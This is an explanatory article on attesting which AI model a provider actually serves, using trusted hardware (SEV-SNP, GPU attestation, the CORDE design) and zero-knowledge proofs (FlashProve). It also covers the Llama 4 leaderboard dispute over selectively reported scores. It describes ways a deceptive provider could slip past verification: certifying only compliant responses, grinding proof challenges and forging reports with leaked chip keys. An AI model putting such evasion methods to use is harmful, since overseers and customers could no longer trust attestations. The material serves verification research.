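# Completeness of attestation: whether the served AI model is the attested one, and whether reported results are cherry-picked

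## What an attestation proves and what it leaves unproven

Attestation of an AI model produces evidence that one particular event happened: certain software started on a certain machine, or a certain answer came from a certain set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The evidence is a certificate that anyone can check by verifying a signature or a mathematical proof. The provider, which runs the model and makes claims about it, usually keeps the model on machines that outsiders never see, so customers, auditors and regulators have mostly had to take the provider's word for what is running. Attestation replaces some of that trust, but how much depends on the claim, because each certificate covers one event and people mostly care about a whole service or a whole series of tests.

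### The Llama 4 Maverick case

A dispute over a leaderboard in April 2025 illustrates the difference, although it involved no cryptography. Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each model. On 5 April Meta released the weights of its Llama 4 Maverick model for anyone to download. The announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), also cited an Arena rating of 1417, enough for second place, but attributed it to "an experimental chat version". The phrase was easy to miss. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the blogger Willison first mistook the ranked model for the released one, then added a correction.

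Three days later the Arena's operators said that the ranked entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (notice reproduced in Willison, 2025). They promised to add the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The gap in rank probably overstates the gap in quality, since many models on the board have only marginally different scores. Still, these were two different models, and the customized one tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

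According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, no Arena rule specifically forbade customised entries, and Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". The votes were also real, so if the Arena had certified that this entry won them, the certificate would have been true. But a developer who downloaded Maverick would have learned very little from it about the model on her own machine. A press report in the AI Incident Database makes this complaint on behalf of developers who choose models by benchmark.

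There was a further problem with the 1417. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 anonymous Meta variants on the Arena in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and the Arena did not require providers to make every variant public. The researchers could not see the variants' final scores, so it remains open whether 1417 was typical of them or the best of the lot. They did measure what selection can do on its own. They entered two identical copies of one of their own models, and the copies came out at 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. Luck alone separated the copies, and a provider free to withdraw the lower score gets to keep the luck. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the Arena. The Arena's operators, 404 Media reported, accepted some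 of the criticisms and disputed some of the numbers.)

The case raises the questions of whether the tested model was the one people got and whether the published result was one of many. Either problem can occur without the other. A provider could test two identical copies of the model it releases and still mislead by publishing only the better score. It could also publish every score it ever obtained and then serve a cheaper model. Both problems may have occurred with Llama 4. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* recounts that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, there may never have been a single model with all the published scores.

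### The tools

Certificates rely on a few cryptographic tools. One is the digest, or hash, which is a short string (commonly 256 bits) that a public procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest. A digest can therefore identify terabytes of model weights.

A signer produces a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the message and that it has not changed since. The message may still be false. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, rejects signed receipts from providers because the signer is the party whose cheating the customer hopes to detect.

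A provider commits to a model by computing a short value $C$ from the weights and some random padding, then publishing $C$. Outsiders learn nothing about the weights from $C$, and the provider cannot later find different weights that match it. The provider "opens" the commitment by revealing the weights and padding that yield $C$, or by proving that it knows them. A commitment covers only the inputs used to compute it. Song's commitment includes the number formats, the sampling rule and the hidden prompts (standing instructions that a provider places around the user's text) as well as the weights, so if a provider quietly swaps the prompt, its setup no longer matches $C$.

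A nonce is a fresh random value that the verifier (whoever checks the claim) sends with a request and expects to find bound into the certificate. Without a nonce, a provider could reuse last month's valid certificate.

Two technologies apply these tools to AI models. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. When the environment starts, the processor computes a digest of what it has loaded there and signs a report containing the digest and the nonce. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes such a system for public agencies that score grant proposals with a language model. The verifier checks that the digest matches an approved one, that the nonce is fresh, and that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer,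 which anyone who accepts the report has to trust.

Zero-knowledge proofs need no trusted chip. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines them as a way for one party to convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For a language model, the statement is that running the committed weights on a certain request produces a certain answer. The weights stay secret, but making the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer.

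### Three claims

Write $x$ for a request, $y$ for the answer to it, and $f_W$ for the computation that a model with weights $W$ carries out, including any random draws in the choice of words. A valid certificate for one response supports the *single-response claim*:

$$\text{there are weights } W \text{ such that } W \text{ opens } C \text{ and } y = f_W(x).$$

Ideally, an attestation would prove that the weights behind the published commitment produced this answer to this request. Real systems prove something slightly different. A trusted execution environment (TEE) report covers the moment of launch. In Bicakci's design, a key created inside the environment then signs each output, so the link between model and answer depends on that key. Song's proofs check random samples of the computation. They show that the provider holds a record of a compliant computation, but not which machine performed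 it.

An attestation also doesn't prove that the answer is good. Bicakci stresses that if an agency consistently applies a poorly trained model or a flawed scoring rubric, its evaluations will be attestable but poor.

The *whole-deployment claim* is about everything the provider served. Let $R_T$ be the set of all requests it answered in a stated period $T$, say a calendar month, and let $k$ stand for the declared configuration: number format, system prompt, filters, and the rules that route requests to machines. With a commitment that covers $k$ as well as the weights, the claim is

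$$\text{for every request } r \text{ in } R_T:\quad y_r = f_{W,k}(x_r), \text{ where } (W,k) \text{ opens } C.$$

The configuration belongs in the formula because a provider can save money without changing the model. The methods Song lists include using lower-precision number formats, truncating the context, reducing the reasoning budget, and returning a cached answer to another user's similar question.

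The *no-selection claim* concerns readings. A reading is any reported measurement of a model or service, such as a benchmark score, the rate at which it refuses requests, or the result of a red-team exercise, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Let $P$ be a rule, fixed before testing starts, that lays down which tests to run, on which versions and how often. Let $A(P)$ be the set of readings that the rule calls for and $B$ the set that the provider publishes. The claim is

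$$B = A(P).$$

Certificates can show that each reading in $B$ is genuine, but not that $B$ includes every reading in $A(P)$. Unless the rule is set in advance, "all the readings" has no definite meaning. Developers test their models constantly, and a provider who decides afterwards which runs were only practice can make almost any published set look complete. For the Arena, Singh and colleagues recommend a rule of this type, under which the site would permanently publish the results of every submitted variant, including private ones, and providers could not withdraw a score. Under that rule, Meta's part of $A(P)$ would have had at least 27 members.

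The single-response claim is about one pair $(x, y)$, whereas the whole-deployment and no-selection claims are about every member of a set. Better cryptography for single responses will not remove this difference. Suppose a provider answers a million requests in a month and supplies valid certificates for 990,000 of them. The certificates prove nothing about the other 10,000, and if even one of those answers came from a cheaper model, the whole-deployment claim is false. A verifier who holds only the certificates also cannot tell that there were a million requests, so she needs a full list of requests from another source. Similarly, to check readings for selection, she needs a full list of test runs.

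### Two meanings of "completeness"

Coverage is the share of a deployment's responses, machines and time to which certificates apply. Attestation is complete when coverage is full and every reading is on record. A verifier would need complete attestation to have evidence both that the whole deployment serves the attested model and that the reported results are not cherry-picked.

"Completeness" has an older meaning in proof theory, and the two are easy to confuse because the same papers are relevant to both. A proof system is complete if an honest prover with a true statement always (or almost always) convinces the verifier, and sound if a dishonest prover with a false statement almost never does. Both properties concern one statement at a time. Song's completeness target is that an honest service should fail to produce a proof for at most one response in $2^{20}$, or about one in a million.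 The same preprint falls back on proving a random one per cent of responses or fewer, to keep the cost of proving across a fleet of machines no higher than the cost of serving. A service could therefore meet the one-in-a-million target while having proofs for only one response in a hundred.

### Who wants which claim, and from what kind of provider

Customers tend to start with the claim about a single response, that the intended model produced it. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that clients of a cloud service have no guarantee of this. Qu, Sun and colleagues note in *zkGPT* that providers have a commercial reason to substitute a smaller model, since it costs less to run. Sometimes one certificate is enough. In Bicakci's setting, a grant applicant who appeals her score wants evidence that the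 declared model and rubric processed her own submission unaltered.

An outside evaluator needs more than that, because the results of testing a model for dangerous capabilities apply to the public service only while the service runs that model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, gives checking this as a main use for proof of which version is running. It adds that developers have their own reason to want such proof, which would help them notice an insider tampering with a deployed model.

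Regulators want the strictest form of the whole-deployment claim, and so would governments that agreed to limit AI development but did not trust one another. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a draft design with such uses in mind. One of its goals is to confirm that data centres deploy only models on an approved list, by randomly sampling records that the operator has committed to beforehand. The no-selection claim matters to anyone who relies on published results, such as a regulator reading a safety report or a developer comparing scores.

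How much evidence is enough also depends on the kind of provider. An honest provider runs what it declares and mainly wants an easy way to show it. A careless provider intends to run what it declares, but a machine misses an update or a setting differs. When users complained of uneven quality after the Llama 4 release, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, attributed it to services that had not yet stabilised their implementations, The Decoder reported. If he was right, the services were running the same weights in different deployments, and none of them was deceiving users. A deceptive provider deliberately runs something other than what it declares.

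Bicakci treats misconfigured and deliberately substituted models as a single threat, which is reasonable for a single certificate because the digest fails to match in both cases. Across a whole deployment, however, the motive matters a great deal. Careless errors usually occur regardless of which responses will carry certificates (unless the certified traffic runs on its own machines), so certifying even one per cent of responses is likely to expose a widespread fault. A deceptive provider who picks the one per cent will pick compliant responses, so the verifier learns nothing about the rest. Song assumes this worst case, a provider who chooses the configuration and which requests to answer, and who can abandon a proof and try again. Against such a provider, the responses to check must be selected outside the provider's control and after the answers are fixed.

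## How hardware attests a running model

Producing a certificate with trusted hardware takes far fewer resources than the alternative, and the large cloud companies already rent out suitable machines. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor reports what software it started but doesn't check the model's answers. If that software can load only the declared weights and is the only software with a particular secret key, then an answer authenticated with that key came from those weights. Each condition needs its own evidence, and the one about the weights is easy to overlook.

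### From launch to the first encrypted request

AMD's version of the technology, SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that usually shares a physical server with others. Normally the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines on a server, can read and change everything inside them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that the designers of SEV-SNP assumed the hypervisor was hostile. A small separate processor on the AMD chip, the Secure Processor, creates an encryption key for each virtual machine's memory and never reveals it to the hypervisor. The hardware also detects attempts to tamper with that memory.

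Attestation starts before the virtual machine runs. The Secure Processor takes in its initial memory one page (4 kilobytes) at a time and updates a running digest with each page:

$$d_i = \text{SHA-384}\,(d_{i-1},\ h_i,\ a_i,\ t_i,\ p_i)$$

Here $d_{i-1}$ is the digest so far, $h_i$ is the hash of the contents of page $i$, $a_i$ is the page's address, $t_i$ is its type and $p_i$ its access permissions. SHA-384 is a standard hash function with a 384-bit output. The final digest is the launch measurement. Each digest feeds into the next, so changing a single byte or loading the same pages in another order changes the measurement. In a typical setup, the measurement covers the firmware, the Linux kernel, the small file system from which the kernel boots, the kernel's start-up options and the initial state of the processor. For the page that will hold the machine's secret keys, the digest includes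 the address but not the contents, so two launches of the same software give the same measurement.

Once the virtual machine is running, the software inside generates a fresh key pair for talking to clients and keeps the private key in encrypted memory. It then requests a report from the Secure Processor and supplies 64 bytes of its choice, which go into the report unchanged. These can be a hash of its public key and the client's nonce. The report is about a kilobyte long and also contains the launch measurement, the firmware versions and some policy flags, one of which shows whether debugging is allowed. The Secure Processor signs the whole report.

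The user's software (the client) receives the report and the public key. The chip's signing key derives from secrets that AMD fused into the silicon during manufacture. An intermediate AMD key certifies the chip's key, and AMD's root key certifies the intermediate one. The client follows this chain to its own stored copy of the root key, since an attacker on the network could supply a false one, and checks that AMD has not revoked the chip's certificate. These checks establish only that a genuine AMD chip produced the report. The client must also compare the launch measurement with the expected value, confirm that debugging is off and that the firmware is recent enough, and recompute the hash of the public key and nonce. If everything matches, the client encrypts its request to the public key. Only the measured virtual machine can decrypt the request, and the answer returns over the same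 protected channel.

The report contains no prompts or answers. The session key links each response to the evidence from the launch, so one report can cover thousands of requests. That link no longer holds if the measured software ever leaks the private key.

The verifier also needs a source for the expected value. If the software is public and its build is reproducible byte for byte, anyone can build it and compute the measurement. A timestamp embedded in one file is enough to make the measurements differ.

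### Extending the evidence to the GPU

Most of a language model's arithmetic happens on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor, and SEV-SNP on its own treats attached devices as untrusted. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI developer Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular), gives two ways to include GPUs in the trusted system. Some GPUs have their own TEE. If a GPU doesn't, engineers have to attach it to the main processor's TEE as an extension.

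According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, each of its recent Blackwell GPUs contains a private signing key, fused in at manufacture, that neither software nor the host system can read. A verification service compares the GPU's signed report and the virtual machine's measurements, which come from AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's equivalent, TDX, with known good values. If they match, the model's owner can safely send the model's decryption key to the virtual machine. This process normally happens once, at start-up.

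### Whether the weights are covered

None of the checks described above involves the model itself. The launch measurement leaves out everything the machine loads after booting, including disks and downloads. Weights usually arrive that way because they are so large (64 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each). A provider could therefore start exactly the software it has published, pass every check, and have that software load a cheaper model. The certificate covers the weights only if the measured code checks them before loading them.

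*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a service that includes this check. To protect privacy, its main purpose, CORDE hides users' prompts from the provider and records any disclosure of a user's data in a log that the user can inspect. Users can rely on these protections only if they know what software is handling their data, so the design connects the processor's report to every component, including the model. The researchers tested the service on a Microsoft cloud machine with SEV-SNP and one NVIDIA H100 GPU, using the open-source inference program vLLM to serve Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights.

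CORDE's software comes in containers, which are packages that hold a program together with the files it needs. The connection from report to weights has three links:

1. The attestation evidence covers the virtual machine's image and a container policy.
2. The policy lists the digest of each container image that may run, along with its start-up commands and the file systems it may use. Software inside the virtual machine admits nothing else.
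3. One of these images contains the expected digests of the model's files. At start-up, a loader hashes the downloaded weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads), and vLLM can load the model only if all of them match.

The host machine supplies the policy, but the user does not trust the host. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains how confidential containers deal with this. At launch, the host must enter the policy's hash in a field of the processor's report. Software inside the virtual machine rejects a policy that does not match the hash, and the user rejects a report whose hash differs from the expected one, so the host cannot supply a lax policy unnoticed.

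CORDE handles the GPU in a similar way. Before vLLM starts, the measured software checks the GPU's attestation and confirms that its protected mode is on. A user who has verified the virtual machine therefore does not need to examine GPU evidence, but does depend on that software having done the check properly. To switch models, the provider would have to change the digests inside the container image, which would change the image's own digest, then the policy, and finally the attestation report.

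Imamura sketches a looser arrangement in which an open-source server hashes whatever weights it loads and includes the hash in the attestation evidence. The user can see which model is running, and the provider can update the model without changing the server. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a study of model substitution, describes a further design for weights that the provider wants to keep secret. The measured program ensures that a given model name always goes with the same hash. Anyone can compute the correct hash for an open model, but for a secret model a constant hash shows only that the provider has not swapped the weights. The model may still have been worse than advertised from the start.

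Much the same reasoning applies to the rest of the configuration. CORDE's policy fixes the start-up commands, including any number format the provider sets there. The evidence covers a system prompt stored in an attested container, but not one that the service fetches from elsewhere after starting, unless the measured code also checks that prompt.

### Certifying a program that nobody may read

A measurement identifies a program, so it helps the user only if somebody has examined that program. But many providers keep their code secret. In those cases, the user gets the expected digest from the provider, and a match shows only that a program with that digest is running. Researchers noticed this problem two decades ago and proposed *property-based attestation*, which certifies that a program has some property the user cares about. Earlier schemes still required somebody to inspect the code,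 but Imamura's proposal moves the inspection into a TEE.

The developer submits the secret source code to two programs, a builder and an auditor, each running in a TEE. Both have to be open to inspection themselves. The builder compiles the code and issues a certificate that binds together

$$(s,\ g,\ m),$$

where $s$ is the digest of the source code, $g$ the digest of the build settings and $m$ the measurement of the finished program. The auditor runs automated tests on the same source code, such as a scan for known security flaws, and issues a certificate that binds

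$$(s,\ g,\ q,\ v),$$

where $q$ is the public configuration of the audit and $v$ the verdict. (The full version also includes a digest of any private material that the audit used, such as a formal proof.) The developer deploys the program in the ordinary way and hands out both certificates.

When a user connects, the running service attests to its own measurement $m'$. She checks the signatures on the two certificates and recomputes the measurements of the builder and the auditor from their public releases. Then she checks that $s$ and $g$ are the same in both certificates and that $m' = m$. If these checks pass, she knows, without seeing the source code, that the running program was built from code that received verdict $v$.

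How much a verdict shows depends on the kind of audit. A proof checker can establish a theorem under stated assumptions, but random testing can only show that nothing failed during that run. A developer could also commission many audits and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises users to specify the audit they require.

These certificates contain no nonce, and developers can reuse them. A nonce shows that a machine is answering now, but the builder and the auditor certify computations that finished before the service went live. An audit of fixed source code does not go out of date just because time passes, so one certificate can serve every user and every machine that runs the program.

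When someone finds a vulnerability in the processor's firmware or microcode, the manufacturer issues a patch and revokes the old version, since an attacker might have used the flaw to forge certificates. Every certificate from the old version then fails verification, including the genuine ones. The developer has to repeat the build and the audit on a patched machine. If the new build has a different measurement, she also has to redeploy the service, which is a good reason to make builds reproducible.

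The idea is still at an early stage. Imamura's prototype runs a security scanner on a Python script inside Intel's SGX, a TEE that protects a single program, and produces a signed report of the verdict. The prototype does not include the builder, and the script is much simpler than a language model. However, the paper suggests that an auditor with a suitable GPU could also run benchmarks on secret weights.

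### What the protection costs

Cai and colleagues measured the performance overhead of running a model inside a TEE. They served Llama 3 8B Instruct, a fairly small model, through vLLM on a single H100 GPU over an encrypted connection, with and without the TEE.

| Measure | Simultaneous requests | Without TEE | With TEE | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
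| Delay before first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Total throughput | 1 | 117 tokens/s | 99 tokens/s | 15% |
| Total throughput | 64 | 971 tokens/s | 943 tokens/s | 3% |

Commercial services handle many requests at once and charge by the token (a word or a piece of one), so Cai and colleagues consider the last row the most important to providers. The loss there is under 3 per cent. The extra delay is larger in percentage terms, but few users would notice 11 milliseconds.

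According to NVIDIA, encryption in protected mode adds a delay each time the main processor hands work to the GPU, so a busy server that hands over large batches loses proportionally less time. Attestation happens at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests.

Results from an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU are weak evidence about the largest models, which providers have to spread across many GPUs. NVIDIA reports that its newer Blackwell chips keep up to 98 per cent of normal inference performance in protected mode, which on some of these chips works across as many as eight GPUs with encrypted links. The 98 per cent is the vendor's own best-case figure. Still, both sources put the slowdown for a busy server at a few per cent, which seems too small to be a good reason on its own for not attesting.

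### Anthropic's design for confidential inference

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) shows how a leading developer might use these tools to protect its model weights from theft and to prove that users' data stays private.

In this design, most of the inference server remains outside the trusted part because engineers change it often. A small program called the loader runs in a separate virtual machine. It decrypts prompts, sends them to the accelerator (the GPU or similar chip that runs the model) and returns encrypted answers. To the rest of the server, the loader looks like an ordinary accelerator. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's secure build server, which signs only code that several engineers have reviewed.

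The evidence comes from a trusted platform module, a security chip that hashes each stage of the boot process. A keyserver compares the final hash with the expected one and releases the decryption keys only if they match. A modified loader gets no keys, so the weights and the prompts stay unreadable.

The design does not use all of SEV-SNP's protections. Not every accelerator fully supports confidential computing, and Anthropic wrote that it would rely on its compute providers for physical security and the hypervisor for now.

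The design also does little to help a customer check which model is answering her. The keyserver checks the evidence, but the announcement describes no comparable check for customers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic class the user's ability to verify the workload as optional, and they acknowledge that without it the user has to trust the model's owner. Anthropic said it was exploring having other parties validate the code and run independent keyservers. An independent keyserver might be able to confirm which encrypted weights it had unlocked and on which machines, but that would go beyond the published design.

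A more recent standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, uses attestation to protect the model's owner as well. In Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the company OPAQUE presents it for developers whose customers run the model on their own machines. The weights stay encrypted until a key broker has checked the attestation of the customer's processor and, where required, of the GPU. Attestation can protect a developer from its customers or customers from a provider, depending on who receives the evidence and decides what counts as a match.

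Anthropic described its work as early research and announced no product. In late November 2026, Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reported that OpenAI was alpha testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even during processing. Anthropic's new system lets business customers store their own prompts and responses and hold the encryption keys. This affects who can read the records, but would not by itself let a customer verify which model produced the responses.

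### Limits of a valid report

A report contains the measurement taken at launch. A client can request a new report with a new nonce at any time, but the measurement will be the same even if an intruder has since taken over the virtual machine. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can help detect some changes made after launch. As Imamura describes it, it hashes files as programs open them and adds the hashes to a protected log, which a verifier can compare with a list of acceptable files. The log would reveal an unapproved program, but presumably not an attack that stays entirely in memory.

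A correct measurement also does not show that the software or model behaves well. Asad and colleagues point out that if the published software contains a backdoor, the processor will measure the backdoored image and sign the result as usual. Similarly, a digest of the weights does not show whether a model gives dangerous answers.

Each report covers one virtual machine on one server. A service with a thousand machines needs a thousand reports, and even these prove nothing about machines that the provider keeps outside the attested set. Some cloud companies prefer not to reveal which chip a customer is using, so AMD offers them an alternative signing key whose certificate does not identify the chip. A verifier cannot easily tell whether two reports signed this way came from different machines, which makes the machines hard to count.

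Attestation depends on the manufacturer's keys remaining secret. Asad and colleagues report that researchers exploited firmware flaws in first-generation SEV-SNP chips to recover the secret behind the signing keys, which is enough to forge reports from the affected chips. Researchers have also documented physical attacks that can break the guarantees of current TEEs when an attacker has access to the running machine. SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks and assumes that whoever houses the hardware can be trusted. That may be reasonable for a bank that rents cloud servers and worries about other tenants, but an AI provider with its own data centre has physical control of the machines meant to verify its claims.

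Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral third party, such as a cloud company with no stake in the outcome, host the builder and the auditor. The same argument seems to apply to the machines that serve the model. The host's neutrality matters because the user cannot recognise a forgery by examining it; as Help Net Security notes in connection with OPAQUE's standard, a signature made with a stolen key is as valid as any other.

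## How a cryptographic proof ties one response to committed weights

Trusted hardware depends on the manufacturer's keys and the physical security of the machine, but a zero-knowledge proof does not. The provider computes a file that the verifier can check with public mathematics, regardless of who owns the chips. Producing this file takes a lot of computation. One earlier system needed more than 14 hours to prove a thousand tokens from a large model. The best published figures are now far lower, but proving a text still takes many times as much GPU time as running the model on it.

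### From weights to proof

The usual tool is a zkSNARK, short for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". "Succinct" means that the proof is short and much quicker to check than the original computation. "Non-interactive" means that the provider can send it as a single file, with no exchange of messages. Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) describes two stages, in which the provider publishes a fingerprint of the weights and later attaches a proof to each response. In more detail:

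1. The provider computes the commitment $C$ from the weights and publishes it. This happens once per model.
2. The provider runs the model on a request $x$ and sends the user the answer $y$.
3. The provider writes the same computation as a long list of equations over a finite field. A finite field can be as simple as the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$, for some prime $p$, with arithmetic that wraps around at $p$.
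4. The provider commits to every intermediate value in the computation, derives some random challenges, and computes a proof that the values satisfy the equations and that the weights among them open $C$.
5. The user checks the proof against $C$, $x$ and $y$. She never sees the weights or the intermediate values.

Most of a language model's computation translates easily into such equations because it consists of matrix products, which use only additions and multiplications. Some steps do not, such as the exponentials used to calculate how much weight to give each earlier word. For these, the prover typically shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table of correct values. In one of Song's tests, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters involved 1.47 billion values, even though it covered just a sample of the computation.

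### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

A single matrix product is enough to show why checking can be so much cheaper than computing. Suppose the provider claims that $MN = Z$, where

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad N=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad Z=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The verifier could redo the multiplication, or she could pick a random vector $r$ and test whether $M(Nr) = Zr$, which needs only matrix-vector products. With $p = 101$ and $r = (2, 3)$, $Nr = (28, 38)$ and $M(Nr) = (104, 236)$, which is $(3, 34)$ after wrapping around at 101. Since $Zr$ is also $(104, 236)$, the claim passes.

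If the provider claims 51 instead of 50 in the bottom right corner, the second entry of $Zr$ becomes 239, which wraps around to 37 rather than 34, and the test fails. The test would have missed this error only if the second number in $r$ had been 0, which has a 1 in 101 chance. For any false product, whatever the size of the matrices and however many entries are wrong, a test with a random $r$ misses the error with probability at most $1/p$. Real systems use far larger fields. Song draws challenges from one with about $2^{192}$ elements.

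The random check saves more computation as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two 5,000 × 5,000 matrices the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications, while the random check takes 75 million.

The provider must commit to $Z$ before $r$ exists. If he knew in advance that $r = (2,3)$, he could add 3 to the 43 and subtract 2 from the 50, and the false product would pass because the two errors cancel ($3 \times 2 - 2 \times 3 = 0$). In a live exchange, the verifier chooses $r$ after the provider commits. A non-interactive proof takes $r$ from a hash of the commitment (the Fiat–Shamir method), so any change to $Z$ changes $r$ unpredictably. A dishonest provider can still try one false $Z$ after another until the resulting $r$ lets one pass, which is known as grinding. With $2^{192}$ possible values of $r$ he has no realistic chance of success, but grinding becomes a serious risk in proofs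 where the random challenge only selects a few parts of the computation to inspect.

In this example the verifier sees all three matrices, but in a zkSNARK the provider sends her only the few values that the tests require, masked with random numbers, along with evidence that those values agree with the commitments. A proof for a whole model links many such tests, so that each layer's output has to be the next layer's input.

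### FlashProve

The most developed public system for large models is FlashProve, which Anthropic released with its code on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* credits the work to Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. On its *Frontier Red Team* page, Anthropic describes FlashProve as "progress" on zkSNARKs, and in the code repository as an unmaintained research artefact. As of early November, Anthropic had announced no plans to build it into its commercial Claude services, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*.

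The team tested FlashProve on a version of Llama 4 Maverick that a third party had compressed to four bits per weight. The model has about 400 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token. The prover needs to handle only those active parameters, and it moves them through the GPU one layer at a time, so one 80-gigabyte GPU and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory are enough.

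| Quantity | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens |
| One-off commitment to the weights | about 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| Commitment file that a client downloads | 6.5 MB |
| Proving speed, one H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores | about 110 tokens/s |
| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Verification | about 17 s on 24 CPU threads, 21 s on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary processing | about 72 times, rising to 94 at the heaviest load |

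Verification looks practical for occasional use. The 19-megabyte proof is thousands of times the size of the text, but an ordinary computer can download and check it in well under a minute. Few customers would do this for every message in a chat, but an auditor could easily check a few hundred responses.

The main obstacle is the cost to the provider. The baseline for the last row is vLLM, the inference program mentioned earlier, running the same model on eight H100s. The comparison is per GPU and covers only the time needed to process a prompt. Servers process a prompt in bulk but generate an answer one token at a time, which usually takes more GPU time per token, so for a service that writes long answers the proofs might add less than 70 times the total bill. Even then, no commercial provider could afford to prove every response. At 72 times, proving one request in 72 would double the GPU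 time.

Proofs also take a while to arrive. *Maverick* (2026), which describes a rival protocol that shares its name with Meta's model, cites FlashProve's own figure of 58.8 seconds to prove one next token after a 1,024-token prompt. At 110 tokens per second, this would take about nine seconds, so the higher speed presumably comes from proving several requests together. The Maverick protocol requires no work from the server beyond running the model, but the client has to do more. In the tests, a client with a GPU stored part of the model and evaluated that part itself.

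Although the main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, Ticong reports that checking every token of the reply made no measurable difference in speed. This matters because a proof about a single token would be of little use. The result makes sense because the prover works on a finished text, and a single pass through the model gives the scores for the next token at every position, so checking more of them adds little work.

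The limit of about 16 million requests per commitment probably comes from the commitment method. Song explains that in schemes of this general type, each proof reveals a few positions of an encoded copy of the weights. Random padding hides the weights at first, but after enough proofs an outsider could solve for them. A service with 16 million proven requests a day would need a new commitment every day. Because the new value of $C$ would look unrelated to the old one, the provider would have to give users some reason to believe that the weights had not changed.

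### What the formal verification covers

A zkSNARK is complicated, and one mistake in its design or code could let false proofs through. The FlashProve team therefore used Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge in the proof-theoretic senses. They also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem.

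That verifier is slow, so the release includes a second one, in C++, for everyday use. The C++ verifier has no formal guarantee, though it agreed with the Lean version on every test proof. A customer with a lot at stake could presumably run the Lean version to settle a doubtful case.

Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. A person still has to judge whether the Lean statements express the intended claims. According to Song, the Lean proofs cover single requests, and the zero-knowledge property for batches is not yet formalised.

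No part of the prover has been formally verified. This matters more for secrecy than for honesty, because a sound verifier will reject a faulty prover's output, but the fault might still reveal something about the weights. The time a proof takes might also depend on the weights and so leak information about them. Anthropic left that problem out of this version, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes. FlashProve also does not try to hide the model's architecture.

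According to Enter.co's *FlashProve*, Anthropic says its own model, Claude, produced the system's improvements by finding new ways to apply tools from the cryptographic literature. Machine-checked proofs are especially useful for work produced by an AI model, because nobody has to trust the author of a proof that Lean has accepted.

### How far the field has come

Song gives figures for several earlier systems. In 2024, ZKML needed 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual processors for an 81-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. By 2025, zkGPT had cut the time for GPT-2 to 21.8 seconds. The system that needed 14 hours was VerInf. According to Infobae's summary, Anthropic's report used it as a comparison because it had proved 1,000 tokens with the same Llama 4 model. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster, although the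 hardware may have differed.

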